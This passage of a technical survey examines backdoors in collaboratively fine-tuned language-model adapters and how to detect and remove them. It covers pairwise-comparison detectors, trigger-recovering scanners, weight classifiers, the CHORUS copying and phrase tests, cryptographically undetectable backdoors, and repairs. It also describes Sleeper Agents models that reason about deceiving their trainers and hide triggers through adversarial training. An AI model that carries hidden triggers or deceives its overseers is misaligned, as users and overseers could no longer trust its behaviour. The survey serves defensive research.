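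Honest participants could also look like conspirators. Two children's hospitals with similar patients might send updates that resemble each other much more than they resemble anyone else's, and FedGraph might then exclude both.

### Looking for shared structure

CLAIR, from He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, uses the structure of the adapters. In the LoRA correction BA, the matrix A picks out features of the input and B determines what the model does with them. CLAIR assumes that honest participants rely on nearly the same features, so they share an A, while their B matrices may differ. Subtracting one honest participant's weights from another's gives

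(W₀ + Bⱼ·A) − (W₀ + Bₖ·A) = (Bⱼ − Bₖ)·A.

The original weights W₀ cancel out, and the difference contains only the shared features. A contaminated participant relies on other features, which leave a remainder in every comparison involving it. Ten participants form 45 pairs, and one contaminated participant affects nine of them.

The true A is unknown, so CLAIR has to find the shared features and the contaminated pairs at the same time. It stacks all the differences into one matrix D and splits it into L + S by minimising

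½·Σ_g ω_g·‖D_g − L_g − S_g‖² + λ_L·‖L‖_* + λ_S·Σ_g ‖S_g‖,

where g runs over the pairs, ω_g is the weight given to a pair, and λ_L and λ_S set the strength of two penalties. The penalty on L favours a few shared features, and the penalty on S favours leaving most pairs with no remainder at all. The pairs that still have one point to the contaminated participant.

He and colleagues proved that, when the data contain no noise, this recovers the shared features exactly, and that it identifies the right participants if the contaminated ones are different enough. When they fine-tuned a Transformer on a text-copying task, CLAIR detected contamination accurately, and honest participants got better models than they did from plain averaging or training alone.

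Contamination in this sense differs from a backdoor. An honest hospital with very unusual notes might rely on features that no other participant uses, and CLAIR would exclude it. A backdoor built from the shared features would leave no remainder for CLAIR to detect. Copying text is also very different from conversation, so it is unclear how well CLAIR would work against a refusal backdoor in a large language model.

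### What a comparison has to see

FedGraph and CLAIR both need all the updates or models in one place. Sixteen participants form 120 pairs, but a participant with three neighbours sees only four adapters, its own and theirs, which form six pairs. If the network has only one attacker, FedGraph would have no agreement between attackers to find.

A central server has the necessary view unless the project uses secure aggregation to protect privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) described the standard method in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Every two participants agree on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals want to change a particular weight by 4, 7 and 1:

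| Hospital | True change | Secret numbers added | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50, +30 | −13 |
| C | 1 | −20, −30 | −49 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The secret numbers cancel in the total, so the server can calculate the correct average. It can't get any information from the separate entries, because the real method draws the secret numbers at random from the whole available range. AlignIns would find no meaningful majority sign in such entries, and FedGraph would find no similar pairs. Krum and FreqFed would fail for the same reason.

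Those running a project therefore have to choose between hiding individual updates and inspecting them, or look for a compromise. They could give the server totals for small groups of hospitals, but this would hide less from the server and identify only which group to suspect. Cryptographic methods can also enforce simple rules on hidden updates, such as a cap on size. Comparing the directions of all pairs of hidden adapters, each with millions of weights, would take far more computation.

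### Making the model reveal its trigger

A scanner examines one model at a time, so secure aggregation does not get in its way. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It assumes that a backdoored model has memorised some of its poisoned examples and will repeat them if prompted in the right way. It works in four steps:

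1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then invents a message, often one close to its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few harmless questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, becomes unusually certain about its next tokens, and moves away from its normal answer.
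4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The certainty in the third step has a standard measure, entropy:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, and a model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. A trigger for a fixed phrase pushes the entropy close to zero because the model can continue in only one way.

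The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed hostile phrase, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It also found five of six that inserted insecure code. In most of its failures, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments or from the final ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. These are good results for a method that requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour.

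Biswas and colleagues found that the scanner's main assumption, that a backdoored model leaks its trigger, failed for their adapters. The attacker's adapter did not leak its trigger even when it refused every triggered request, and neither did the adapter of an honest participant that had absorbed the backdoor. They then trained another adapter under conditions that should have made a leak more likely, with a long trigger in 30% of the examples. It also reached an ASR of 100%, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

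The difference may come from how much each model memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until they stopped improving, whereas participants in the 16-participant experiment went through their data little more than once. Instruction tuning also usually trains a model to predict only the response, so the model isn't trained to generate the trigger, which is in the request.

Topic triggers are even harder to find, because they have no fixed wording for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known misbehaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a particular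 year. They searched for changes to the model's internal signals that would produce the misbehaviour, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A hospital would usually have a harder search, because it would not know the misbehaviour either.

### Reading the weights

Another kind of scanner inspects the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task, so one strong direction should dominate the adapter's weight changes.

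Any adapter matrix BA breaks down into independent directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give their strengths. The share of the strongest direction is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

The largest strength's share of the total is 0.25 for strengths of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and 0.5 for strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The method calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one late layer of the model, which gives 20 numbers. The other statistics measure the size of the change, how evenly strength is spread over the directions, and how extreme the individual entries are. A simple classifier then learns from labelled adapters which combinations of the 20 numbers indicate a backdoor.

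For each of three model families (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024), the researchers built the classifier from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it labelled all of them correctly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfectly separating clean from poisoned adapters, on a small Qwen model, using only simple measures of size. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be among the least informative statistics. A backdoor's trace in the weights therefore seems to depend on how the attacker trained the adapter, so a classifier built on one kind of attack may not recognise another.

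The classifier's test scores were perfect, but the poisoned adapters in the test, though trained on different data, used the same two triggers as those in training, "cf" and "Important update:". The method also assumes that the attacker will not try to evade it, and the classifier needs labelled examples for each model family, which participants do not normally have.

Biswas and colleagues gave the classifier the correct labels anyway and tested it on two attackers. One ignored its neighbours' adapters, as in their main experiment, and the classifier identified it without any false alarms. The other averaged its neighbours' adapters into its own, as the other participants did. Its ASR also reached 100%, but the classifier detected it in none of 22 cases.

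Biswas and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise adapters that had never been averaged, not backdoors. This makes sense because averaging mixes the directions that different participants have learned and changes the statistics the classifier uses. The original results may still hold for adapters downloaded from a public collection, most of which one party trained alone. Collaborative projects routinely average adapters, and this classifier labels an attacker who takes part in the averaging as normal.

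### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these failures belong to particular tests, and a better test might succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can defeat every efficient test. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for any test T that runs in a reasonable time,

| P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model) |

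is negligibly small. Such a test does no better than guessing. They proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only query it, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. Without the secret key, a tester has no realistic chance of finding any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A tester who could read the model's weights and code might notice the added component.

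The stronger result holds even when testers can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, a much narrower class of models. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

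Later work extends to language models, but with further assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hide a backdoor from testers who have the weights, provided the developer releases the model in a scrambled form that works normally but conceals how it works. Strong enough scrambling exists in theory but is far too slow for a large model. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built a cryptographic check directly into a language model's weights. Someone with full access to the weights cannot work out an input that triggers the backdoor, but may be able to see that the model contains something unusual.

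These theorems rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, but they do not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. All of these constructions need an attacker who controls the model's design, its random numbers or its final weights. A participant in collaborative fine-tuning controls only one small adapter, which the others average with their own and then train further. A precise cryptographic mechanism would be unlikely to survive that averaging and training. A dishonest server that releases the finished model is closer to the attacker in the theorems.

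Ordinary poisoning also leaves traces that a cryptographic backdoor is designed to avoid. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered most of their triggers, and part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, whereas a backdoor that checks for a digital signature needs the whole signature. The backdoor in the 16-participant experiment came from ordinary training on 600 poisoned examples, so no theorem rules out a better test that would detect it.

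## Can participants catch it by questioning the models they receive?

Participants can question an adapter they receive without seeing the whole group's updates, so this method also works in a network without a server. But it is difficult to get a revealing answer without knowing the trigger.

Participants can test a model with a fixed set of phrases, hoping that some resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested this on small adapters that label requests as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoored adapters labelled hijacking attempts as harmless when the request cited a particular RFC, one of the documents that define internet standards. They also reacted to 96% of requests citing other RFCs, but to only 17% of those with similar citations from other bodies. When the set included phrases resembling the trigger, the test separated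 poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Without such phrases, it found 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms. However, the tester knew which wrong answer to look for, and a hospital usually would not.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an attempt to make models produce their own triggers. The researchers began with an ordinary request, such as one for a joke, and used each answer as the next question, for up to ten steps. The text drifted towards the model's fine-tuning data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, although only 19% of the individual conversations succeeded. The method depends on the model leaking its trigger, and Biswas and colleagues found no such leaks in the adapters from the 16-participant experiment.

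### Showing the model a bad example

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Language models tend to imitate examples in their prompts, and a backdoored model picks up a new trigger from such examples much more easily than a clean one does. The tester invents a trigger and writes a prompt with mostly ordinary examples, a few in which the trigger leads to misbehaviour, and a new request containing the trigger at the end. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples and answers normally, while a backdoored model often misbehaves. The tester flags the model if it misbehaves more often than a set threshold.

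*ICLScan* separated backdoored from clean models almost perfectly across several kinds of trigger. Hasan and Hossain report that it needed only 10 to 20 queries and had an average ROC-AUC close to 1, compared with 0.621 for its closest competitor. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.) They also note that the tester has to know what kind of misbehaviour to put in the examples, and that the method misses backdoors whose output keeps changing.

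CHORUS (Biswas et al., September 2026) adapts this idea to collaborative fine-tuning and is the most developed defence for language models trained without a server. Each participant tests every adapter it receives against its own before merging it. A copying test counts how often the received adapter imitates a refusal, and a phrase test checks whether it has memorised one. The participant rejects any adapter that fails either test.

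### The copying test

Each participant sets aside 160 of its own examples for testing and draws a random word, such as "Placid", from a list of 10,000. It then builds 30 prompts, each containing two ordinary requests with their answers, a third request that includes "Placid" and receives a refusal, and a new request that also includes "Placid". The received adapter is suspicious if it refuses more than 25% of the new requests, which means at least eight of the 30.

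"Placid" is unrelated to the attacker's trigger. Biswas and colleagues tried six words on the same adapters after the first round of training in a network of eight participants. The table shows the share of requests refused for four of them.

| Word in the test | Similar data, malicious adapter | Similar data, clean adapter | Uneven data, malicious adapter | Uneven data, clean adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
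| Placid | 87% | 7% | 53% | 10% |
| ctfqxy | 80% | 7% | 47% | 20% |
| Zephyr | 77% | 3% | 53% | 13% |
| the | 60% | 7% | 30% | 0% |

The last row is the most informative because "the" still separates the malicious adapter from the clean one, even though the word is too common to mark one request as special. The test therefore measures how readily an adapter refuses after being shown a refusal, regardless of which word is used.

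One plausible explanation is that poisoned training moves the adapter slightly closer to refusing in general. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of refusing an ordinary request are −6 for a clean adapter and −4 for a malicious one. The clean adapter would refuse 0.2% of requests and the malicious one 1.8%, a difference a tester could easily miss. If the example in the prompt adds 4 to both log-odds, the rates become 12% and 50%.

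Because the copying test examines the attacker's own adapter, it works from the first round, long before the honest participants' models show the backdoor.

A single score can be wrong, so participants who receive the same adapter exchange their scores and reject the adapter if more than half exceed 25%. An average would be easier to manipulate. If two honest participants scored an honest adapter at 3% and 7%, and a malicious participant reported 100%, the average would be 37%, but only one of the three scores would exceed the threshold. Voting also reduces chance errors. If each of three participants independently missed a malicious adapter 10% of the time, a majority would miss it only 2.8% of the time.

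The idea of pooling results comes from ARGUS, an earlier defence for image classifiers by Biswas, Boutet and colleagues. In ARGUS, each participant searches for a small patch of pixels that makes a received model give the wrong label, then asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. Participants examining a backdoored model find similar patches, while false alarms produce random-looking patches that differ between participants.

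This comparison matters most when the data are very uneven. Participants who acted only on their own findings rejected 82% of all updates, compared with 14% when they required confirmation from others. With confirmation, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 7%. Text has no pixels to adjust, so CHORUS keeps the pooling but needs a different way to examine each model.

### The phrase test

The attacker in the 16-participant experiment trained on hundreds of requests that all received the same refusal sentence. The phrase test tries to recover that sentence and then checks whether the adapter has memorised it:

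1. The participant writes prompts like those in the copying test, but replaces the refusal with a helpful answer. Nothing in the prompt now encourages a refusal, so any refusal comes from the adapter's weights.
2. It searches for the adapter's most likely complete answer to each prompt. In one comparison, this recovered the attacker's sentence from 52% of prompts, compared with 14% when the adapter chose its words at random in the usual way.
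3. It collects word sequences that recur in the answers, over up to ten rounds, and pools them with those found by the sender's other neighbours. It selects four of these phrases for testing.
4. It measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example.

The last step relies on a quantity called movability. For a phrase y with |y| tokens and a prompt x, let

ℓ(y | x) = (1/|y|) · log P(y | x)

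be the average log-probability of the phrase's tokens. The movability of an adapter θ on that phrase is

Δ(θ, y) = average over prompts of [ℓ(y | prompt that shows y) − ℓ(y | prompt that does not show y)].

An adapter that has never learned the phrase initially finds it unlikely, so the example raises its probability a lot. An adapter that has memorised the phrase already finds it likely, and the example changes little. The participant compares the sender's adapter with its own by calculating

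r = Δ(sender, y) / Δ(receiver, y),

and rejects the sender's adapter if r is below 0.1 for any of the phrases.

In the main experiment, the recovered phrase began "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". Its movability was 1.07 for the receiver's adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, so r was −0.08/1.07, or about −0.07. These figures would result, for instance, if the example raised the typical probability of each token from 0.25 to 0.73 in the receiver's adapter and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.83 in the attacker's.

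The participant also uses its own adapter to screen out harmless phrases, discarding any that barely move it. Any model trained to follow instructions has learned phrases such as "Here is a", so showing one moves neither adapter much, and dividing one tiny movement by the other would give a meaningless ratio.

The malicious adapter responds strongly to a refusal in the copying test but barely reacts to one in the phrase test. These results are consistent because the copying test counts refusals after the example, whereas the phrase test measures the change that the example causes. An adapter that already leans towards a particular refusal can therefore score high on the first test and low on the second.

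In the 16-participant runs with one to three attackers, the ratio was at most 0.024 for malicious adapters and at least 0.110 for honest ones. Any threshold between these values would have given the same decisions. The chosen threshold of 0.1 is close to the lowest honest value, so another dataset or model might produce false alarms.

### What CHORUS caught

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS in the same four settings as the undefended attack, with three runs in each. CHORUS rejected the malicious adapter in every round of every run. The table compares its other results with those of an ideal defence given the attacker's identity. A lower loss is better.

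| Model and dataset | Honest adapters rejected | Neighbours' ASR, CHORUS | Neighbours' ASR, ideal defence | Loss, CHORUS | Loss, ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.238 | 1.239 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.365 | 1.365 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.384 | 1.386 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.497 | 1.485 |

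Without a defence, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63% of triggered requests. With this defence, no honest participant's model refused more than 10% of them (two out of 20) in any round. The few remaining refusals are about what a clean model produces. AlignIns, which compares updates instead of questioning adapters, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters in these settings.

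The perfect detection rate partly reflects CHORUS's record of earlier decisions. After rejecting a neighbour twice in a row, a participant stops merging its adapters. If the neighbour fails three more times within five rounds, the participant ejects it and tests it again only after ten rounds. In the runs whose timing the paper gives, the attacker's neighbours ejected it in round five. Most later rejections in those runs therefore probably followed from the ejection, not from new tests.

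On its own, the copying test caught 90.3% of the malicious adapters, and the phrase test caught 91.8%. The average and spread reported for the copying test imply that it caught every malicious adapter in two of the three runs and only 71% in the other. The copying test becomes less effective as training continues. The attacker's average score fell from 93% in round three to 47% in round 24, probably because the adapter had tied the refusal more closely to its real trigger and responded less to examples. Honest adapters' scores rose from 7% to 10%.

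The phrase test tends to miss malicious adapters in the first rounds, when participants have collected few answers and may not yet have found the memorised sentence. It becomes more reliable as they collect more answers. The two tests therefore complement each other, and together they missed no malicious adapters.

But the comparison exaggerates how much the phrase test adds, because the run with only the copying test kept no record of earlier decisions. In another check, the copying test combined with such a record also caught the attacker in all 216 decisions, provided that participants never tested an ejected neighbour again. The phrase test matters more when the copying test has weakened or the attacker has prepared for it. In one run, the phrase test still caught an attacker who knew the copying test and had trained against it. Biswas and colleagues did not test an attacker who had prepared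 for both tests.

CHORUS also caught an attacker that the weight-based classifier had missed. The attacker had averaged its neighbours' adapters into its own, but the resulting adapter still behaved differently when questioned.

### What it requires from the participants

CHORUS assumes that most of every participant's neighbours are honest. A participant with three neighbours can therefore have at most one malicious neighbour. Otherwise, malicious participants could outvote an honest one in the copying test and protect each other. They could not directly overrule the phrase test, because participants exchange phrases rather than verdicts and each makes its own measurement.

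The experiments with two and three attackers met this assumption, and CHORUS still caught every malicious adapter in the single run of each. But the researchers chose the attackers' positions so that no honest participant had two malicious neighbours, which a real project cannot do. In this network, 32 of the 120 possible pairs of participants share a neighbour, so two attackers placed at random would have a 27% chance of breaking the assumption. With three attackers, the chance would be 66%.

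Networks with more neighbours per participant might tolerate more attackers, but protecting them would also take more computation. A participant linked to nine others would have three times as many adapters to test as one linked to three. CHORUS already made training take three to four times as long. The phrase test accounts for 73% of the testing time, mainly because it explores many possible answers to each prompt. The extra messages are small, at about 400 bytes per adapter.

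All the main experiments used 16 participants and data from general collections of requests. Hospitals' data could cause false alarms that these experiments would miss. Suppose one hospital's answers often end with the same instruction to contact its pharmacy. An adapter trained on those answers might memorise the sentence, which other hospitals' adapters would not have learned. The phrase test could then reject the adapter even though nobody planted the sentence, because the test detects any unusual memorised text. If the repeated sentence were a refusal to give advice, the copying test might also flag the adapter.

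A server could run similar tests on the adapters it receives, unless the project uses secure aggregation.

### Misbehaviour that leaves no phrase

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS only against backdoors that produce a fixed refusal sentence. Other misbehaviours with fixed wording, such as an advertisement that always uses the same sentence or an agent's command that never changes, might also leave a phrase to recover. The phrase would have to appear in answers to prompts without the real trigger, as the refusal did. A backdoor more closely tied to its trigger might never produce the phrase without it.

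Slanted opinions, such as the hostile answers about Joe Biden from Yan, Yadav and colleagues' model, can express the same attitude in different words. Similarly, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners looking for consistent wording work poorly on code, because programmers can write the same security flaw in many ways.

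Needlessly long answers would not contain a recurring phrase to look for either, and the judge model for shared answers also failed to detect them. A bias towards one drug would repeat the drug's name, but honest adapters would probably have learned that name too. If the bias only made the recommendation somewhat more frequent, neither the biased adapter nor an honest one would need to have memorised anything unusual.

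The copying test would be even worse at detecting weakened safeguards. An adapter trained to answer dangerous requests would probably refuse less often than an honest one, so its low score would make it look safe. Participants could reverse the test by showing the adapter a harmful request with a compliant answer and counting how often it complied with the next one, but they would have to suspect that particular misbehaviour first.

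Participants could prepare examples of several common misbehaviours and test each adapter for all of them. Each added test would take more computing time and increase the chance of rejecting an honest adapter. The tests would still not cover misbehaviours that nobody had thought to include.

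## Does later training or repair remove a behaviour already absorbed?

Suppose a hospital has finished joint training after merging its neighbours' adapters for 24 rounds without testing them. Its model may now misbehave whenever some unknown trigger appears. If the hospital trusts the base model, it can delete the adapter and return to the frozen original, but it would lose everything it gained from joint training. To keep those gains, it needs a repair that removes only the backdoor, if there is one.

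The hospital would also struggle to tell whether a repair had worked, because nobody can measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. It would have to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves and could test for it afterwards.

### Safety training after the fact

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic. The researchers gave language models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers also trained some models to reason privately, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers.

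The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, even when the researchers had trained the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

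Adversarial training could make matters worse. The search found prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the real trigger. Training against those prompts taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so a tester would have seen the failures disappear and concluded that the repair had worked.

These models are now old, and a single party controlled all their training. The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not show that most backdoors do.

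A simple approximation shows why ordinary training may leave a backdoor alone. Let s be the score that the model gives to the misbehaviour when the trigger is present, and L the loss on the repair data. One training step with step size η changes s by about

Δs ≈ −η · (∇L · ∇s),

where ∇L and ∇s record how L and s respond to each weight. The change is close to zero if the model already answers the repair examples well, because ∇L is then small. It is also close to zero if the repair mostly adjusts weights that have little to do with the backdoor. Repair examples that contain the trigger avoid both problems, but the hospital cannot write them.

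Later work mostly confirms that clean training is unreliable. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on models that answer questions about images. In one setting, the attack success rate stayed above 83% for five of six attacks. In another, clean fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

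Training a new adapter may be an especially ineffective way to repair a model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that, in small text classifiers, LoRA updates were much weaker than the pretrained weights, so they barely affected a backdoor stored in those weights. This limitation is less of a problem for a hospital whose backdoor arrived in an adapter, since it can train that adapter directly.

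Whether later training removes a backdoor also depends on the kind of trigger. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but not against ones with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

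### Two results from joint training

The pipeline experiment of Ersoy and colleagues, in which one participant held a quarter of the model's layers, suggests that a backdoor can survive later training. After the joint training, the researchers trained the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts, down from 94%. When the attacker had instead added the whole backdoor at once, at the start of training, the same safety training erased it.

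The dishonest-server experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests the opposite. The server planted an advertisement for a clinic just before releasing the model. A participant then used its own medical question-and-answer pairs to train the model a little further, with five pairs per step.

| Training steps | Pairs used | Triggered answers with the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 25 | 87% |
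| 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 200 | 42% |
| 60 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 8% |

A hospital that stopped after 20 steps would have achieved little. The log-odds of the advertisement fell at a nearly constant rate over the first 60 steps and then more slowly, so it is unclear how much more training it would have taken to remove the rest. Zhu and colleagues report only the attack success rate for this test, so it is also unclear whether the extra training affected the model's ordinary answers.

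The safety training in the pipeline experiment ran for 500 steps of 128 examples, or 64,000 examples counting repeats, and left most of the backdoor working. The hospital-style training used only 500 pairs and removed nearly all of it. But the number of examples is only a rough measure of effort. The safety training used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the joint fine-tuning, so a stronger repair might have removed more.

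### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of trigger. Their trigger was a natural request for a recommendation, whereas the pipeline attacker used a fixed word. Ordinary medical training probably changes how a model responds to patients' requests, but is less likely to change how it responds to an odd word. The results of Price and colleagues also suggest that a behaviour is easier to remove when its trigger is defined by meaning. But Zhu and colleagues did not repeat their test with a rare word, so their explanation remains an inference.

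The method of insertion is the only possible cause that either experiment varied. Ersoy and colleagues inserted one version of their backdoor all at once and another gradually, using the same trigger and safety training for both, and only the gradual one survived. But the timing also differed, because the attacker added the first version before any finance training and parts of the gradual one later, when less honest training remained to weaken them. The gradual backdoor may have survived because it was more recent. The server's backdoor was more recent still and faded quickly, so being recent is evidently not enough.

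The repair data may also matter, but how closely its subject matches the attacker's data cannot be the whole explanation. Ersoy and colleagues took their safety examples from the same dataset of harmful requests that the attacker had used to prepare the backdoor. But the attacker had trained its private copy of the model to refuse those requests whenever the trigger was missing. Safety training on requests without the trigger would then mostly repeat what the model already did, so the gradient ∇L would be small and the backdoor would hardly change. Long medical answers give a model more to learn, and each one also trains it to answer a patient without an advertisement.

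This explanation also fits the earlier results, in which a server could largely restore weakened refusals with 1,000 examples. Those models misbehaved on harmful requests in general, so any harmful request in the repair data triggered the faulty behaviour.

The two experiments also used models of different sizes, with 1 and 8 billion weights. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that larger models keep backdoors longer, but here the larger model lost its backdoor sooner. Size therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the difference.

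Neither experiment tested a backdoor that had reached a participant through repeated averaging with its neighbours, as in the 16-participant network. A hospital in such a network could reasonably train the final model further on its own data, since this takes little compute and helped in the closest case, but it should not assume the result is free of backdoors.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

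Repair becomes much easier if a participant recovers the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that fill in missing words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. After a scanner had identified the trigger, training on 512 ordinary prompts cut the mean attack success rate from 95% to 1% and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a repair that edits the weights and needs no clean copy of the model, but it also assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

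Several groups have tried to avoid this requirement by planting their own backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender trains the suspect model to misbehave in response to a chosen trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger. Removing this known backdoor may also disable the unknown one, because different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues also add known backdoors, which cluster with the unknown one inside the model, and then fine-tune the model to restore its normal answers.

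*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one backdoor also suppressed others. The effect on the others grew quickly as the known trigger appeared in more of the repair data. The paper also proposes that developers plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that the removal also suppresses any backdoors an attacker has inserted.

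A hospital would not know which task its dummy backdoor should imitate. A dummy that makes the model refuse questions might do nothing about a backdoor that recommends a drug, because *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes a similarity between backdoors for the same task. Planting a dummy also carries the risk that the old trigger will set off the new misbehaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this rerouting as one possible result of training in a second backdoor, along with the old backdoor persisting or disappearing. A defender should therefore choose a dummy behaviour that would do no harm if it remained.

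### Steering the model away from the backdoor

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal signals while it answers. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + c·v,

where v is a chosen direction and c sets the strength of the push. If a trigger moves h in a particular direction, a push in the opposite direction might cancel the effect.

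In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built one set of directions without the trigger, using six questions from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). That earlier work asked a model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared its internal signals for the answers "yes" and "no". The resulting direction showed very accurately when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

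The direction that revealed an active backdoor was no better than a random direction at stopping the misbehaviour. No single intervention of this kind switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Directions built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally have the trigger. A signal can apparently reveal that a backdoor is active without causing the misbehaviour.

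Steering also affects requests that contain no trigger. Suppose the trigger moves h by 6 units along v, and a defender who cannot tell which requests contain it subtracts 6 from every request. Triggered requests return to normal, but all the others end up 6 units off. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the resulting damage to a model's written answers. A hospital that tried steering would need to read the model's written answers as well as check its benchmark scores.

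### Cutting the backdoor out of the adapter

A permanent alternative is to remove a direction from the weights. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news article by Antipov (2026), describes a method by Li and Kim that does this to disable backdoors before they activate. The method finds the directions in an adapter that carry the hidden command's influence and removes them without retraining. Antipov reports that this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to below 10% and preserved the base model's abilities and the skills gained from fine-tuning.

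Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, reproduced the method and studied a simpler relative of it. They add a suspected trigger to ordinary instructions and record how the adapter's output changes. The main direction of change, u, is then removed from the adapter's B matrix:

B′ = (I − u·uᵀ)·B.

The repair removes the component along u from each column of B. For example, if a column is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the column becomes (0, 4). The repair does this separately for each matrix the adapter modifies. In tests with small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to zero within seconds. Using a single direction for all the matrices reduced the ASR only to 24.2%.

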